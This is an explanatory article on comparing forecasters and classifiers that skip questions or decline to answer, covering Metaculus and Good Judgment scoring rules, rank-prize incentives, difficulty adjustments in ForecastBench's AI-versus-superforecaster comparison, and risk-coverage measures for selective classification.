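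A scoring rule stays proper if every forecast earns a fixed bonus. But if an organiser adds 10 points to Metaculus's baseline score, a forecast of 50% earns 10 points whatever the outcome, and someone who forecasts 50% on a thousand questions earns 10,000.

The bloggers Zvi Mowshowitz and Ross Rheingans-Yoo objected that the points gave people poor incentives when deciding whether to forecast and how much effort to put in. Someone who spent one second on each of a thousand questions could outscore someone who spent an hour researching one. On a prediction market, by contrast, careless traders lose money to people who know more.

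Metaculus's founder replied in a post listed as Aguirre (2021), *A primer on the Metaculus scoring rule*. As Astral Codex Ten summarises the reply, Metaculus becomes more useful as people make more predictions, so it makes sense to award a few points for each one, and people still earn many more points by being right. Anyone who wants points without effort does best to copy the existing forecast, which leaves it unchanged. But copying makes the forecast look better supported than it is, since a thousand people may seem to have reached the same figure independently.

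Aguirre's reply is a reasonable defence of the crowd forecast but a weak defence of the ranking. Sempere and Lawsen wrote that one of them, who was among Metaculus's top 50 forecasters, estimated that a newcomer could reach the top 100 within a few months by copying the median without thinking. They also found that at least one of the top ten had done worse per question than the crowd. They were less worried about newcomers who start from the median and adjust it slightly, because the adjustments may improve the crowd's forecast and the newcomers get a lot of practice.

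### What baseline totals reward

In November 2023 Metaculus replaced the points with two leaderboards, one of which adds up baseline scores. This leaderboard gives nobody a reason to skip a question, but easy questions earn far more points than hard ones. Dana earns about 71 points on average for a question she can forecast with 95% confidence, and about 3 for one she can forecast with 60% confidence. If she has time for only some of the questions, she should start with the easy ones, even if everyone else can answer them just as well.

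A commenter on the announcement asked whether people could collect endless points by copying the crowd. Metaculus agreed that always doing so would earn a high total, but said that hiding the crowd's forecast for a period reduced the problem and that it would watch for copying.

Total scores also reward people simply for taking part. A blogger at Entropic Thoughts finished in the top 50 of a tournament with more than 800 participants, but thought this sounded more impressive than it was because almost everyone else had left most of the questions unanswered. In the blogger's view, anyone who tried could beat more than 700 people.

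### Why Metaculus pads short records with zeros

The second leaderboard uses the average peer score and is meant for people who research a few questions thoroughly. Metaculus says that when it ranked people by their plain average, the winners had answered fewer than five questions and been extremely lucky. It then required at least 30 questions, and the winners had answered between 30 and 40. When it raised or lowered the threshold, people just above it still dominated the top ranks.

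The final version has no threshold. If someone has answered fewer than 40 questions, Metaculus adds imaginary questions with a score of zero to bring the total to 40. Someone who has answered only one question and scored 100 on it therefore has an average of 2.5.

Up to 40 questions, this works like a fixed list. Someone with 30 answers and a total of 600 has an average of 15, because the total is divided by 40, and another question worth 10 points raises it to 15.25. Above 40, forecasters can again gain by skipping questions that would lower their average. Someone with 40 answers and an average of 20 who earns 10 points on another question sees their average fall to about 19.8.

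A forecaster's average score can fall when they answer a new question, even if they forecast it as well as their other questions. In an example from Metaculus, someone joins a question halfway through and does 20 points better than the other forecasters from then on, but averaging over the question's whole duration halves their score to 10. Weighting each question by how long the forecast stood would keep their overall average at 20. Metaculus also considered letting people decide, before their first forecast on a question, whether that question should count. It acknowledged that, without such changes, an average may discourage strategic users from answering some questions.

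### Whether skipping under peer scores is cherry-picking

In a tournament that adds up peer scores, a forecaster should skip a question if they expect to score worse than the others who answer it. Suppose Eli has no idea whether an event will happen, but knows that everyone else has read a report that lets them forecast it correctly at 90% or 10%. His honest forecast is 50%, which earns him about −37 points on average. As long as the crowd's forecast is hidden, he does better by abstaining.

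Eli gains nothing by looking for easy questions, so this isn't cherry-picking in the usual sense. He would benefit from answering a very hard question if the others were likely to do even worse. By abstaining, he also honestly reveals that he doesn't expect to know more than the average entrant. However, the organiser may lose something when he abstains. Even a below-average forecast can improve the crowd's combined forecast if its errors tend to differ from everyone else's, since opposite errors cancel out.

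The total score can still mislead someone who wants to hire a forecaster. Suppose Dana expects to score +10 on each of five questions and −10 on each of the other five, while Eli expects +4 on each of the ten. If Dana answers only her five good questions, she expects 50 points to Eli's 40. If both must answer every question, she expects 0 and Eli still expects 40. An employer who can choose which questions to give Dana should prefer her. An employer who needs answers to all ten should prefer Eli, so a tournament for that employer should require an answer to every question.

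The reference point also affects how many people should abstain. Metaculus's older relative score compared forecasters with the median forecast, which few could beat, so most had negative scores. Metaculus found that this demoralised many of them and discouraged them from entering tournaments. Peer scores use an easier standard, the average performance of other forecasters.

Any score that compares forecasters with each other gives them a reason to make the others do worse. Sempere and Lawsen point out that a forecaster could open many fake accounts and use them to enter bad forecasts on the questions that forecaster had answered. A more ordinary problem is that people stop sharing what they know. One top-ten forecaster told Sempere and Lawsen about writing fewer comments over time, especially in tournaments with cash prizes, after realising that sharing was against their own interest.

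### How Good Judgment treats unanswered questions

The Good Judgment Project, which won a forecasting tournament run by the US intelligence research agency IARPA, used Brier scores. When participants skipped a question, the project gave them the median score of the people in their group who had answered it. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Summary of my participation in the Good Judgment Project* worked out that the best strategy was to choose questions where one expected to beat the median forecaster, "even if those questions look difficult".

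This reverses Dana's incentive in the opening example. She expects a Brier score of 0.24 on her hard questions, so answering them would worsen her average if skipped questions didn't count. But if she expects the group's median score on them to be 0.30, answering improves her result. As with peer scores, she should abstain only where she expects others to do better.

Good Judgment Open, the company's public platform, shows members their average Brier score over the days on which they had an active forecast. Dana can improve this kind of average by skipping hard questions. The platform also calculates an accuracy score, for which Schuler and colleagues give the formula. For each day on which a member has a forecast, the platform subtracts the median Brier score of everyone with a forecast that day from the member's own. It then adds up these differences and divides by the number of days the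 question was open, so a day without a forecast counts as zero.

Schuler and colleagues object to how this rule treats people who are wrong. In their example, an event happens on the third day, and two people each give it a 25% chance, one from the first day and the other from the second. The first person gets the worse score, even though they started with less information. The objection is fair if the score is supposed to measure skill. But forecasters who expect to do worse than the median should wait or abstain, and the rule gives them a reason to.

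A more serious flaw concerns questions that resolve early. Good Judgment Open, as Sempere and Lawsen described it in 2021, divided by the number of days until the question resolved, without adding zeros for the days that remained. They give the example of an event with a 10% chance of happening within two weeks. If it doesn't happen by then, it never will, and the question stays open for the rest of the year. An early "yes" makes the first two weeks count for the whole score, whereas a "no" makes them count for only 2/52 of it. The best forecast for those two weeks is therefore

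0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 2/52) ≈ 74%

With a 1% chance that the event happens on the first day of a two-year question, and no chance afterwards, the best first-day forecast is 88%. Sempere and Lawsen give 99.86% because they entered the probability as 1 instead of 0.01. They found a similar pattern in a real question about whether Thailand's prime minister would leave office, where the crowd's forecast was too high at the start. They doubt that anyone did this deliberately. People may have learned from their scores that high early forecasts earned better scores.

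### Why prizes for rank distort forecasts and abstentions

Even a well-designed total score can create bad incentives if only the top few forecasters win anything. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) describes two people competing for one prize on a single question. One believes the event is 80% likely, and the other forecasts 90%. If the first person reports 80%, they win only if the event doesn't happen, which they think has a 20% chance. If they report 95% instead, they win if the event happens, which raises their estimated chance of the prize to 80%.

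Real competitors do think this way. Andrew Landgraf won a 2017 college basketball forecasting contest on Kaggle, a site for machine-learning competitions. He modelled both the games and his competitors' likely entries, then searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five. Modelling his competitors' entries did not improve his forecasts of the games.

Prizes for rank also change who should abstain. Suppose Dana leads Eli by 100 points before the last question of a contest that adds up baseline scores. Dana believes the event is 80% likely, so an honest forecast would earn her 28 points on average. But Eli can't gain more than 99.9 points, so Dana is certain to win if she abstains. If she forecasts 80% and the event doesn't happen, she loses 132 points and Eli can win by leaving the question blank.

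Now suppose that Dana leads by only 60 points and has skipped the question, while Eli has no idea of the answer. Entering 50% or abstaining would maximize his expected score under an ordinary baseline score, but either choice leaves him in second place. If he enters 80%, he has a 50% chance of gaining 68 points and winning the contest. Entering 80% lowers his expected score by 32 points, but like a student guessing under binary grading, he loses nothing that matters to him, because he would otherwise finish second.

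Adding more questions to a contest reduces the problem but may not remove it. Sempere and Lawsen simulated a tournament with five questions about quantities and 30 rivals, in which one forecaster knew the true probabilities. This forecaster finished in the top three 13.5% of the time when reporting them honestly, and 17.3% of the time when distorting two of the forecasts. Distorting one forecast helped much less when the tournament had about ten questions or more.

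Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2024) prove in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* that, however many questions there are, the best forecaster can have a reason to report more moderate probabilities than they believe, much as a leader plays safe. Many people had assumed that this incentive would disappear as the number of questions grew. They also show that two contestants will be roughly honest if they are unsure enough about the outcomes and about which of them is better. Contestants may often be that unsure in practice, but an organiser can't count on it when one entrant is a known favourite.

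### Choosing the winner by lottery

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest with a single prize can always make honesty better for the forecaster than every dishonest forecast if the forecasts and outcomes alone determine the winner. Such a contest has a finite number of possible results, while forecasters can choose from infinitely many probabilities, so some dishonest forecasts will do just as well as the honest one.

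Their solution is to award the prize by lottery and let accuracy determine each person's chance. With n forecasters and one question, a forecaster wins with probability

(1/n) × (1 + own score − average score of the others)

The score here must be proper and lie between 0 and 1, such as 1 minus the Brier score. The forecasters' chances of winning add up to 1, and each forecaster maximises their own chance by maximising their expected score, so they do best by reporting what they believe. In the two-person example, the person who believes 80% has a 50.5% chance of winning if they report 80%, but only 49.4% if they report 95%.

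This lottery barely favours the best forecaster. No one's chance of winning can be more than twice an equal share, so in a contest with 100 people even a perfect forecaster has at most a 2% chance. Averaging the probabilities over many questions doesn't raise this limit. Witkowski and colleagues therefore propose a second version that holds a separate lottery for each question and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. As the number of questions grows, the best forecaster's chance of winning approaches 100%. This version guarantees honesty only if the questions are independent, meaning that learning about one would not change a forecaster's beliefs about another. A tournament with several questions about the same election would break this condition.

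Neither version works with an unlimited log score, which can't be rescaled to a range from 0 to 1. Metaculus's log scores on yes-or-no questions have a limited range because Metaculus doesn't accept forecasts of 0% or 100%. Once rescaled, they would give each person a chance of (1/n) × (1 + peer score/691), where 691 is the highest possible peer score.

Witkowski and colleagues assume that everyone forecasts every event, but an organiser could allow abstentions by giving anyone who skips a question a 1/n chance in that question's lottery. The forecasters who answer would share the remaining probability according to the same formula, with their scores compared only with each other's. A forecaster would then answer when they expected to beat the others who answered, and would have no reason to guess in the hope of catching up.

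## Comparing forecasters who answered different questions

An organiser who fixes the list of questions in advance can decide how to score a skipped question, but someone who judges forecasters afterwards may have only a table of forecasts with many gaps. The Good Judgment Project let people choose their questions, and *An IRT forecasting model* (Bo, Budescu and colleagues, 2017) reports that more than 4,300 forecasters left almost 66% of the possible forecasts blank over three years. Bo and colleagues argue that such gaps aren't random, because people prefer questions that look easy or fall in a field they know.

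A judge could compare forecasters only on the questions they all answered, but the more forecasters there are, the fewer questions they all share. Bo and colleagues give the example of two financial analysts, one covering carmakers and the other telecoms companies, who may have no questions in common.

Suppose three people and a large crowd are asked four yes-or-no questions. The table shows the probability each gave to what happened, and their average Brier score over the questions they answered.

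| Forecaster | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 | Average Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 80% | 80% | – | – | 0.040 |
| Eli | 90% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 0.165 |
| Femi | – | – | 60% | 60% | 0.160 |
| Crowd median | 90% | 90% | 40% | 40% | 0.185 |

Dana has by far the best average, but she answered only the two easy questions, and Eli did better on those (0.025 against 0.040). Femi, who answered none of the questions Dana did, did better than Eli on the two hard ones (0.160 against 0.305).

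### Filling the gaps

One repair is to enter a forecast for each skipped question and average over all four.

| Forecast entered for a skipped question | Dana | Eli | Femi | Someone who answered nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.145 | 0.165 | 0.205 | 0.250 |
| The crowd median | 0.200 | 0.165 | 0.085 | 0.185 |

Entering 50% for skipped questions penalizes forecasters for skipping anything they know something about. Femi falls to last place because each skipped question adds 0.25, although the first two were so easy that the crowd scored 0.01 on them. Dana loses much less by skipping the hard questions, on which the crowd did worse than a 50% forecast would have. The rule gives forecasters a good reason to answer if they hear about it beforehand. But as a way to measure skill afterwards, it scores every skipped question as if the forecaster knew nothing about it, even if Femi skipped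 questions because of a holiday.

Entering the crowd median for skipped questions ranks the forecasters in the order that the shared questions suggest, with Femi first and Dana last. But it also scores people on the crowd's forecast wherever they gave none, so someone who answered nothing scores 0.185 and finishes ahead of Dana, who made two reasonable forecasts. This method suits an employer who already has the crowd's forecast and wants to know how much each person would improve it, but it doesn't show how well someone would forecast alone.

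### Subtracting each question's difficulty

A judge can avoid inventing forecasts by estimating how hard each question was and subtracting that estimate from everyone's score on it. Statisticians call such an estimate a *question fixed effect*. The simplest estimate is the crowd's Brier score, which is 0.01 on each of the first two questions and 0.36 on each of the others. After the subtraction, Dana averages +0.03, Eli −0.02 and Femi −0.20, where a negative number means better than the crowd.

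These are the same differences from the crowd as in the previous table, but the judge now divides each person's total by the number of questions they answered instead of by four. This doubles Femi's lead, but it also doubles the effect of any luck Femi had, because Femi's whole score now depends on two questions.

If there is no crowd forecast, the judge can estimate difficulty from the forecasters' own scores. In a *two-way fixed effects* model, each score is the sum of a number for the forecaster, a number for the question and a random error. The judge chooses the numbers that minimize the sum of the squared errors. In the example, Dana is 0.015 worse than Eli on the questions they share, and Femi is 0.145 better than Eli on the questions those two share. The model therefore puts Femi 0.160 ahead of Dana. This comparison depends entirely on Eli, so if he was unlucky on question 4, Femi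 will look too good.

Metaculus has explored a way to judge difficulty without reference to other forecasters. Someone who believes an event has an 80% chance of happening expects a Brier score of 0.16, which a judge could compare with their actual score. However, a forecaster who always enters 50% both expects and gets 0.25, so a perfect match is not evidence of skill.

### Why specialists still have an advantage

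Subtracting difficulty corrects for what makes a question hard for everyone, but not for the advantage of answering questions one is well informed about. Suppose questions 3 and 4 concern elections in a country Femi knows well, and that Femi would have given only 60% to the right outcomes on questions 1 and 2. If Femi had answered all four, Femi's adjusted average would be −0.025 instead of −0.20, barely ahead of Eli's −0.02.

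The two-way model has the same flaw, because it assumes that Femi's advantage over Eli carries over to every question. Schuler and colleagues explain that gaps in the data matter unless every question calls for the same skill. In their example, an expert on the car industry may forecast car sales better than sales in finance and insurance. They suggest modeling each person's skill separately for each question. But if Femi made no forecasts on the first kind of question, a judge still has little evidence about how good those forecasts would have been.

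How much this matters depends on whether people can tell which questions suit them. In *Effects of Choice Restriction on Accuracy and User Experience*, Widmer, Summerville and colleagues (2021) cite earlier work in which crowds answered general-knowledge questions more accurately when people chose their own. In one of their own experiments, 270 novices each forecast three questions, either chosen from a menu of 5, 10, 15 or 25 or assigned without a choice. They found no evidence that having less choice made the novices less accurate.

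Widmer and colleagues suggest that novices may not know what they are good at predicting, which is harder to judge than what they already know. Adjusting for question difficulty may be enough to compare them fairly. The result is less reassuring for comparing professional analysts, who have spent years on one industry and know that their strength lies there.

### Using the choice of questions as evidence of skill

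Another approach borrows from *item response theory*, which test designers use to compare students who sat different exams. In 2016, Merkle, Steyvers and colleagues, in *Item Response Models of Probability Judgments*, adapted it to forecasts. Their model first stretches the scale from 0% to 100% so that it has no upper or lower limit. In a simplified form that Schuler and colleagues set out, the model then says

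stretched forecast = easiness + time effect × days left + usefulness of skill × skill + error

The forecast here is the probability a person gave to the outcome that occurred. Each question has its own easiness, time effect and usefulness of skill, and each person has a level of skill. Suppose the average forecaster gives the right outcome a probability of 50%. If usefulness is 1, someone whose skill is one standard deviation above average typically gives it 84%. If usefulness is 0.2, as it might be for a question about the oil price, they typically give it only 58%. Forecasts on the question with usefulness 1 therefore provide more information about people's skill.

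Bo and colleagues built a related model around the Brier score. They estimated people's skill from three years of Good Judgment Project data, and these estimates predicted fourth-year Brier scores better than either plain average Brier scores or the 2016 model did. They also better predicted how active people would be.

Both models leave out missing forecasts. This is safe only if forecasts are *missing at random*, meaning that, given the data the judge has, knowing that a forecast is missing doesn't help any more in predicting what it would have been. If Dana skipped questions 3 and 4 because she had no idea of the answers, the assumption fails. Merkle and colleagues thought it unlikely to hold for their full data of 1,593 people and 199 questions. They used only the 241 people who had answered nearly all of 133 two-option questions, and acknowledged that such keen forecasters differ from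 the rest.

In 2017, Merkle and colleagues extended the model to use good forecasters' tendency to answer more questions. They concluded that data on people's choices could improve estimates of ability over those from forecasts alone.

A forecaster's choice to answer or abstain can be evidence of skill. Suppose half of all forecasters are good and have an 80% chance of answering each question, while the others are weak and have a 40% chance. Eli answered all four questions, which is 16 times as likely for a good forecaster as for a weak one, so there is a 94% chance that he is good. Dana and Femi each answered two, which gives each of them a 31% chance of being good. These figures use only the number of questions answered, and the judge would then update them using the forecasts themselves.

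The link between skill and participation is only a tendency, so an expert with little free time would get too low an estimate. The link might also weaken if forecasters knew that the model used it. Merkle and colleagues note that their model could encourage participation, but some of the extra forecasts might come from people who answered only to look skilled. The method is therefore safer for research on past forecasts than for awarding prizes.

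### How ForecastBench adjusts for difficulty

ForecastBench, a benchmark from the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with people who answered different questions. Every two weeks, the systems give probabilities for 500 yes-or-no questions. Half are *market questions* from prediction markets and forecasting platforms (for example, whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030). The rest are *dataset questions*, which a program generates from sources such as economic statistics and Wikipedia.

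*ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) compared models with superforecasters and members of the public on the same 200 questions from 2024. Newer models have answered only later questions, so their plain Brier scores could be better or worse than the superforecasters' merely because the questions changed. In October 2025, *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) introduced an adjusted score. Its calculation on the main leaderboard has four steps.

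1. On a market question, subtract the Brier score of the market price on the day forecasts were due. On a dataset question, subtract a difficulty estimated with two-way fixed effects.
2. Average the results separately for each type of question.
3. Add back the average difficulty of all questions of that type, and convert the result to a Brier Index (100% minus its square root).
4. Average the two indices to get the overall score.

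*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) rebuilt the market scores from the published code and data as of 11 August 2026. On the 57 market questions from their round that had resolved, the superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.0830 and the market had 0.1003, so the superforecasters' adjusted score is −0.0173. Adding back the average difficulty of 0.0769 gives 0.0596, or an index of 75.6.

An AI system must answer at least 95% of the questions to appear on the leaderboard, and the benchmark enters a forecast of 50% for any it skips. Under this rule, skipping can't improve a system's expected score, calculated from its own probabilities, and it can worsen its actual score substantially. A system that normally scores 0.08 and skips a random 5% of questions worsens its average by 0.0085, about half the superforecasters' lead over the market.

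When the forecasters made their forecasts matters more here than which questions they chose. The 39 superforecasters forecast once, on 21 July 2024. Bastani and colleagues acknowledged that GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, shared no questions with them, so the comparison was "fully extrapolated through intermediate models". On dataset questions, those models link GPT-4.5 to the superforecasters as Eli links Dana and Femi. On market questions, the market itself provides the link. If markets have become more accurate since 2024, beating them is harder now, and the adjustment favours the superforecasters.

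Dominus reports that the institute tested the method on simulated forecasters whose true ranking was known. The adjusted score's ranking correlated at 0.91 with the true ranking, compared with 0.81 for peer scores and 0.64 for plain Brier scores.

But subtracting the market's score is fair only if a forecaster's advantage over the market is the same on easy and hard questions. Dominus examined 423,396 resolved forecasts and found that when the market's Brier score was 0.10 higher, the average forecaster's was only about 0.067 higher. The adjustment therefore gives the average forecaster too much credit for hard questions. The effect is smaller among strong forecasters, and correcting for it would move the superforecasters' score only from −0.0173 to −0.0179, slightly in their favour.

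### The dispute over the superforecasters of 2024

The argument began in earnest in July 2026 with the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The top AI system, from Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters, with a p-value of 0.41, meaning that a gap like the one observed would be common if the two were equally accurate. Submissions from xAI and Google DeepMind had p-values between 0.14 and 0.16. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which the institute considers the better test of human-like judgement because many concern one-off events.

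A high p-value doesn't prove that two forecasters are equal, especially when one side's market score is based on only 57 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute warned that the extrapolation from 2024 becomes less reliable over time, and said that the overlapping margins of error fit parity better than an AI lead.

Good Judgment, which sells its superforecasters' forecasts, had already objected to the comparison in April. Its *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* called the difficulty adjustment a serious attempt at a real problem, but said the superforecasters had faced many questions under severe time pressure and without working in teams. In July, Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* added that the AI systems keep improving while the human forecasts are a "frozen" snapshot with little updating, and cited randomised trials in which teams consistently outperformed individuals.

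Adjusting for question difficulty can't resolve these objections, because it doesn't correct for the conditions in which people forecast. But the human score is the median of several people's forecasts, about eight per question according to Good Judgment, and taking a median cancels some individual errors. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's October 2025 post thought it unfair to compare a single model with such a median.

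Good Judgment also suspects that AI systems copy market prices. The leaderboard gives them a price from ten days before the forecasts are due, and Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. The superforecasters saw market prices too. Dominus calculated that a forecaster who submitted the supplied price would have an index of 70.9 on market questions, and one who could have used the price on the due date would have 72.3. Cassi's system had 76.6 and the superforecasters 75.6, so copying alone doesn't explain either result, though the system and the superforecasters may both have started from the price and adjusted it.

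Of the 527 entrants that Dominus tested, 442 did significantly worse than the market price, and none did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. Both did significantly better without the correction, which is a reasonable standard because others had singled them out beforehand.

The published indices are also hard to compare across dates. In April, Good Judgment reported that the superforecasters led by 80.3 to 75.8 on market questions. By August the superforecasters' index had fallen to 75.6, although their forecasts had not changed, because the average difficulty that the benchmark adds back in step 3 had risen by 37%, which lowered everyone's index. AI systems did improve over that period. With step 3 undone, the best AI system in April was about 0.002 worse than the market price, and Cassi's system in August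 was 0.022 better.

Comparisons with new human forecasts avoid the extrapolation. Good Judgment describes a *Financial Times* test in which an AI system only matched the market on US interest-rate decisions, a narrow set of questions. It says its superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on such decisions.

The Forecasting Research Institute planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026. If people and current AI systems answer the same questions, researchers can compare them without estimating how difficult the questions are. Good Judgment warned that repeating the old design would merely "reset the clock". The company wants a contest that lets forecasters update their forecasts and decision-makers propose the questions.

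## Measuring classifiers that may decline to answer

Two classifiers given the same X-rays may reject different ones, so comparing their error rates raises the same problem as comparing forecasters who chose their own questions. But unlike a forecaster who skips a question, a classifier usually produces a label and a confidence score even for the cases it rejects, so an engineer can calculate how it would have done with more or fewer rejections.

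Researchers also call classification with a reject option *selective classification*. *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) describes such a classifier as a pair (f, g), where f assigns a label to each case and g determines whether the case is accepted. Usually g accepts a case if its confidence score reaches a cut-off. Coverage is again the share of cases accepted, and *risk* is the error rate among them (25% on Ana's quiz).

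### Drawing a risk-coverage curve

Suppose classifiers A and B each label the same ten X-rays and get three wrong. An engineer ranks each classifier's cases from most to least confident. A's errors rank second, ninth and tenth, and B's rank fifth, sixth and seventh. The engineer then lowers the confidence cut-off to accept one more case at a time, and at each step divides the number of errors so far by the number of accepted cases.

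| Coverage | A's errors so far | A's risk | B's errors so far | B's risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% |
| 20% | 1 | 50% | 0 | 0% |
| 30% | 1 | 33% | 0 | 0% |
| 40% | 1 | 25% | 0 | 0% |
| 50% | 1 | 20% | 1 | 20% |
| 60% | 1 | 17% | 2 | 33% |
| 70% | 1 | 14% | 3 | 43% |
| 80% | 1 | 12.5% | 3 | 37.5% |
| 90% | 2 | 22% | 3 | 33% |
| 100% | 3 | 30% | 3 | 30% |

Plotting risk against coverage gives a *risk-coverage curve* for each classifier. A's risk jumps to 50% at its second case, then falls as correct labels follow that one error. B makes no errors up to 40% coverage, then makes three in a row. The curves cross at 50% coverage.

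Only the order of the confidence scores affects the curve. If A reported half its usual confidence on every case, the engineer could halve the cut-off and get the same results. A badly calibrated classifier can therefore have an excellent curve, although its Brier score would be poor.

### Choosing where to operate

A clinic has to pick one point on the curve. One way is to price errors and rejections, as Chow did. Suppose each rejection costs $10 of a doctor's time. If an error costs $30, A does best by accepting eight cases, which costs $50 (one error and two rejections), and B does best by accepting four, which costs $60 (six rejections). If an error costs $50, the same choices cost $70 for A and $60 for B, so B becomes the better classifier.

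A clinic that can't put a number on both can instead set a target for risk or coverage, as Franc and colleagues describe. With a maximum risk of 15%, A can accept eight cases and B only four. With a maximum of 10%, A can accept only one, while B can still accept four.

These figures are too optimistic, because the engineer chose the cut-offs after seeing which labels were wrong. The same cut-offs might give a much higher risk on new X-rays.

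### Guaranteeing an error rate

El-Yaniv and Wiener studied the strictest target, a classifier that never errs on the cases it accepts. They assume that the labels contain no noise and that the correct rule is among the candidate rules. Suppose a clinic knows that some cut-off on a fluid measurement separates ill patients from healthy ones. In its training data, the highest reading for a healthy patient is 4 mm and the lowest for an ill one is 7 mm. Every cut-off between the two fits the data, so the classifier declines to classify new patients in that range and can't be wrong about the rest.

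El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that no other error-free method can guarantee higher coverage. If the list of possible rules is finite, the upper bound on the share of rejected cases shrinks in proportion to 1/m, where m is the number of training examples. If the list is infinite, the classifier may have to reject everything. The assumptions also fail easily, since a single healthy patient with a reading of 9 mm would show that no exact cut-off exists.

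In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) allow for noisy labels and aim for a low error rate instead of zero. Their method needs a trained classifier, a confidence score and a set of labelled cases not used in training. The user chooses a maximum risk and a small allowed probability, δ, of exceeding it. The method has four steps.

1. Sort the labelled cases by confidence and try a cut-off in the middle.
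2. Count the errors among the accepted cases and calculate an upper bound on the true risk. If the true risk were any higher, so few errors would be very unlikely.
3. If the bound is below the maximum risk, lower the cut-off to accept more cases. Otherwise, raise it.
4. Repeat, halving the range of cut-offs each time. With 5,000 cases this takes 13 rounds, so each round may use only a thirteenth of δ.

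The bound depends heavily on the number of labelled cases. A classifier with a true risk of 1% would have a 4.9% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of classifying 300 accepted cases without an error. If the engineer fixed the cut-off beforehand, 300 error-free cases are enough to say with 95% confidence that the risk is below 1%. B's four error-free X-rays would show with the same confidence only that its risk is below 53%.

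Geifman and El-Yaniv set δ to 0.1% and tested the method on standard image collections. On ImageNet, where an answer counted as correct if the true label was among the classifier's five best guesses, the method guaranteed a risk of at most 2% at 59% coverage. The risk measured on separate images was 1.9%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, it guaranteed a risk of at most 1% at 79% coverage, using a classifier that was wrong about 6.5% of the time when it answered for every image.

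The guarantee assumes that the labelled cases and all future cases are independent draws from the same source. It also applies only to the average over accepted cases, not to each X-ray.

The guaranteed risk can differ a lot from the risk measured in a test. *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026), a small CIFAR-10 study that trained a single classifier, reports the target, the bound and the observed error separately. The target was 5%. With 1,000 labelled images, one confidence score accepted 84.8% of the test images, with an observed error of 2.05%. The bounds had to be conservative because they covered 315 combinations of score, cut-off and sample size at once. With only 250 labelled images, two of the five scores couldn't guarantee 5% at any cut-off.

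### Comparing classifiers at the same coverage

*Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes one model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of them right, and another that answers 80% and gets 90% right. The first has a lower error rate, but the second might also reach 99% accuracy if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about. Similarly, B's risk of zero at 40% coverage looks better than A's 12.5% at 80%, but at the same 80% coverage B's risk is 37.5%.

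A tester can compare two systems fairly by adjusting their cut-offs until both answer the same share of cases. *Sensor-Free Shockable Rhythm Classification During CPR Using the Existing ECG Channel* (2026) compares a program that helps defibrillators recognise heart rhythms during CPR with four rival rules, each made to reject exactly as many segments of the recordings as the program did. The program had the lowest error rate in all twelve test conditions, but the best rival's error rate was only 2.7% to 10.9% higher in relative terms.

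A classifier may have a lower risk at the same coverage because it makes fewer errors overall or because its confidence scores better separate correct labels from wrong ones. The risk at full coverage reflects only the overall error rate, which is the same for A and B. Researchers often measure how well the scores separate the labels with the *AUROC*, the share of pairs of one correct and one wrong label in which the correct label has the higher confidence. It is 71% for A (15 of 21 pairs) and 57% for B (12 of 21), while random confidence scores would average 50%.

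*What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (2023) compared 523 ImageNet classifiers. One reached 99% accuracy at 47% coverage and 95% at 80% coverage. EfficientNet-V2-XL couldn't reach either accuracy at any coverage. Rejecting uncertain cases doesn't remove the errors that a classifier makes at its highest confidence.

Zhang and colleagues separate the two abilities exactly when two methods start from the same language model. At coverage c,

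risk = (original error rate) / c − (net share of answers corrected) − ((1 − c) / c) × (share of withheld answers that were originally wrong)

The net share corrected is the number of wrong answers made right minus the number of right answers made wrong, all divided by the number of questions answered.

Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong and has to withhold 50 answers. An outside filter withholds 50 answers, 35 of them wrong, which leaves 5 errors among the 50 answers given, a risk of 10%. A retrained version of the model withholds only 30 of the originally wrong answers, but it also corrects a net 7 of the answers it gives. This leaves 3 errors, a risk of 6%. The retrained model has the lower risk even though it is worse at choosing what to withhold.

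Zhang and colleagues found something similar when they compared a model trained to abstain with a filter that used a strong confidence score. On average over nine comparisons, 84.3% of the answers the trained model withheld had originally been wrong, compared with 84.6% for the filter. The trained model's remaining advantage came from giving better answers.

### Summarising the curve in one number

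Developers who don't know how a classifier will be used often want one figure for the whole curve. The most common is the *area under the risk-coverage curve* (AURC), which for ten cases is the average of the ten risks. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) proposes a correction that divides the accepted errors at each cut-off by the number of all cases, not just the accepted ones. The area under the resulting curve is the AUGRC, where the G stands for "generalized".

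| Measure | A | B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk at 40% coverage | 25% | 0% | B |
| Risk at 80% coverage | 12.5% | 37.5% | A |
| Coverage with a risk of at most 10% | 10% | 40% | B |
| Coverage with a risk of at most 15% | 80% | 40% | A |
| AURC (lower is better) | 0.224 | 0.197 | B |
| AUGRC (lower is better) | 0.12 | 0.15 | A |

AURC ranks B first, although A makes the same number of errors and is better at recognising them. AURC penalises A's confident error heavily because the risk at low coverage is an average over very few cases. On a test of 1,000 cases, AURC gives the most confident error nearly 11 times the weight of an error halfway down the confidence ranking, while AUGRC gives it about twice the weight.

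On a large test, AUGRC depends only on accuracy and the AUROC:

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × accuracy × (1 − accuracy) + ½ × (1 − accuracy)²

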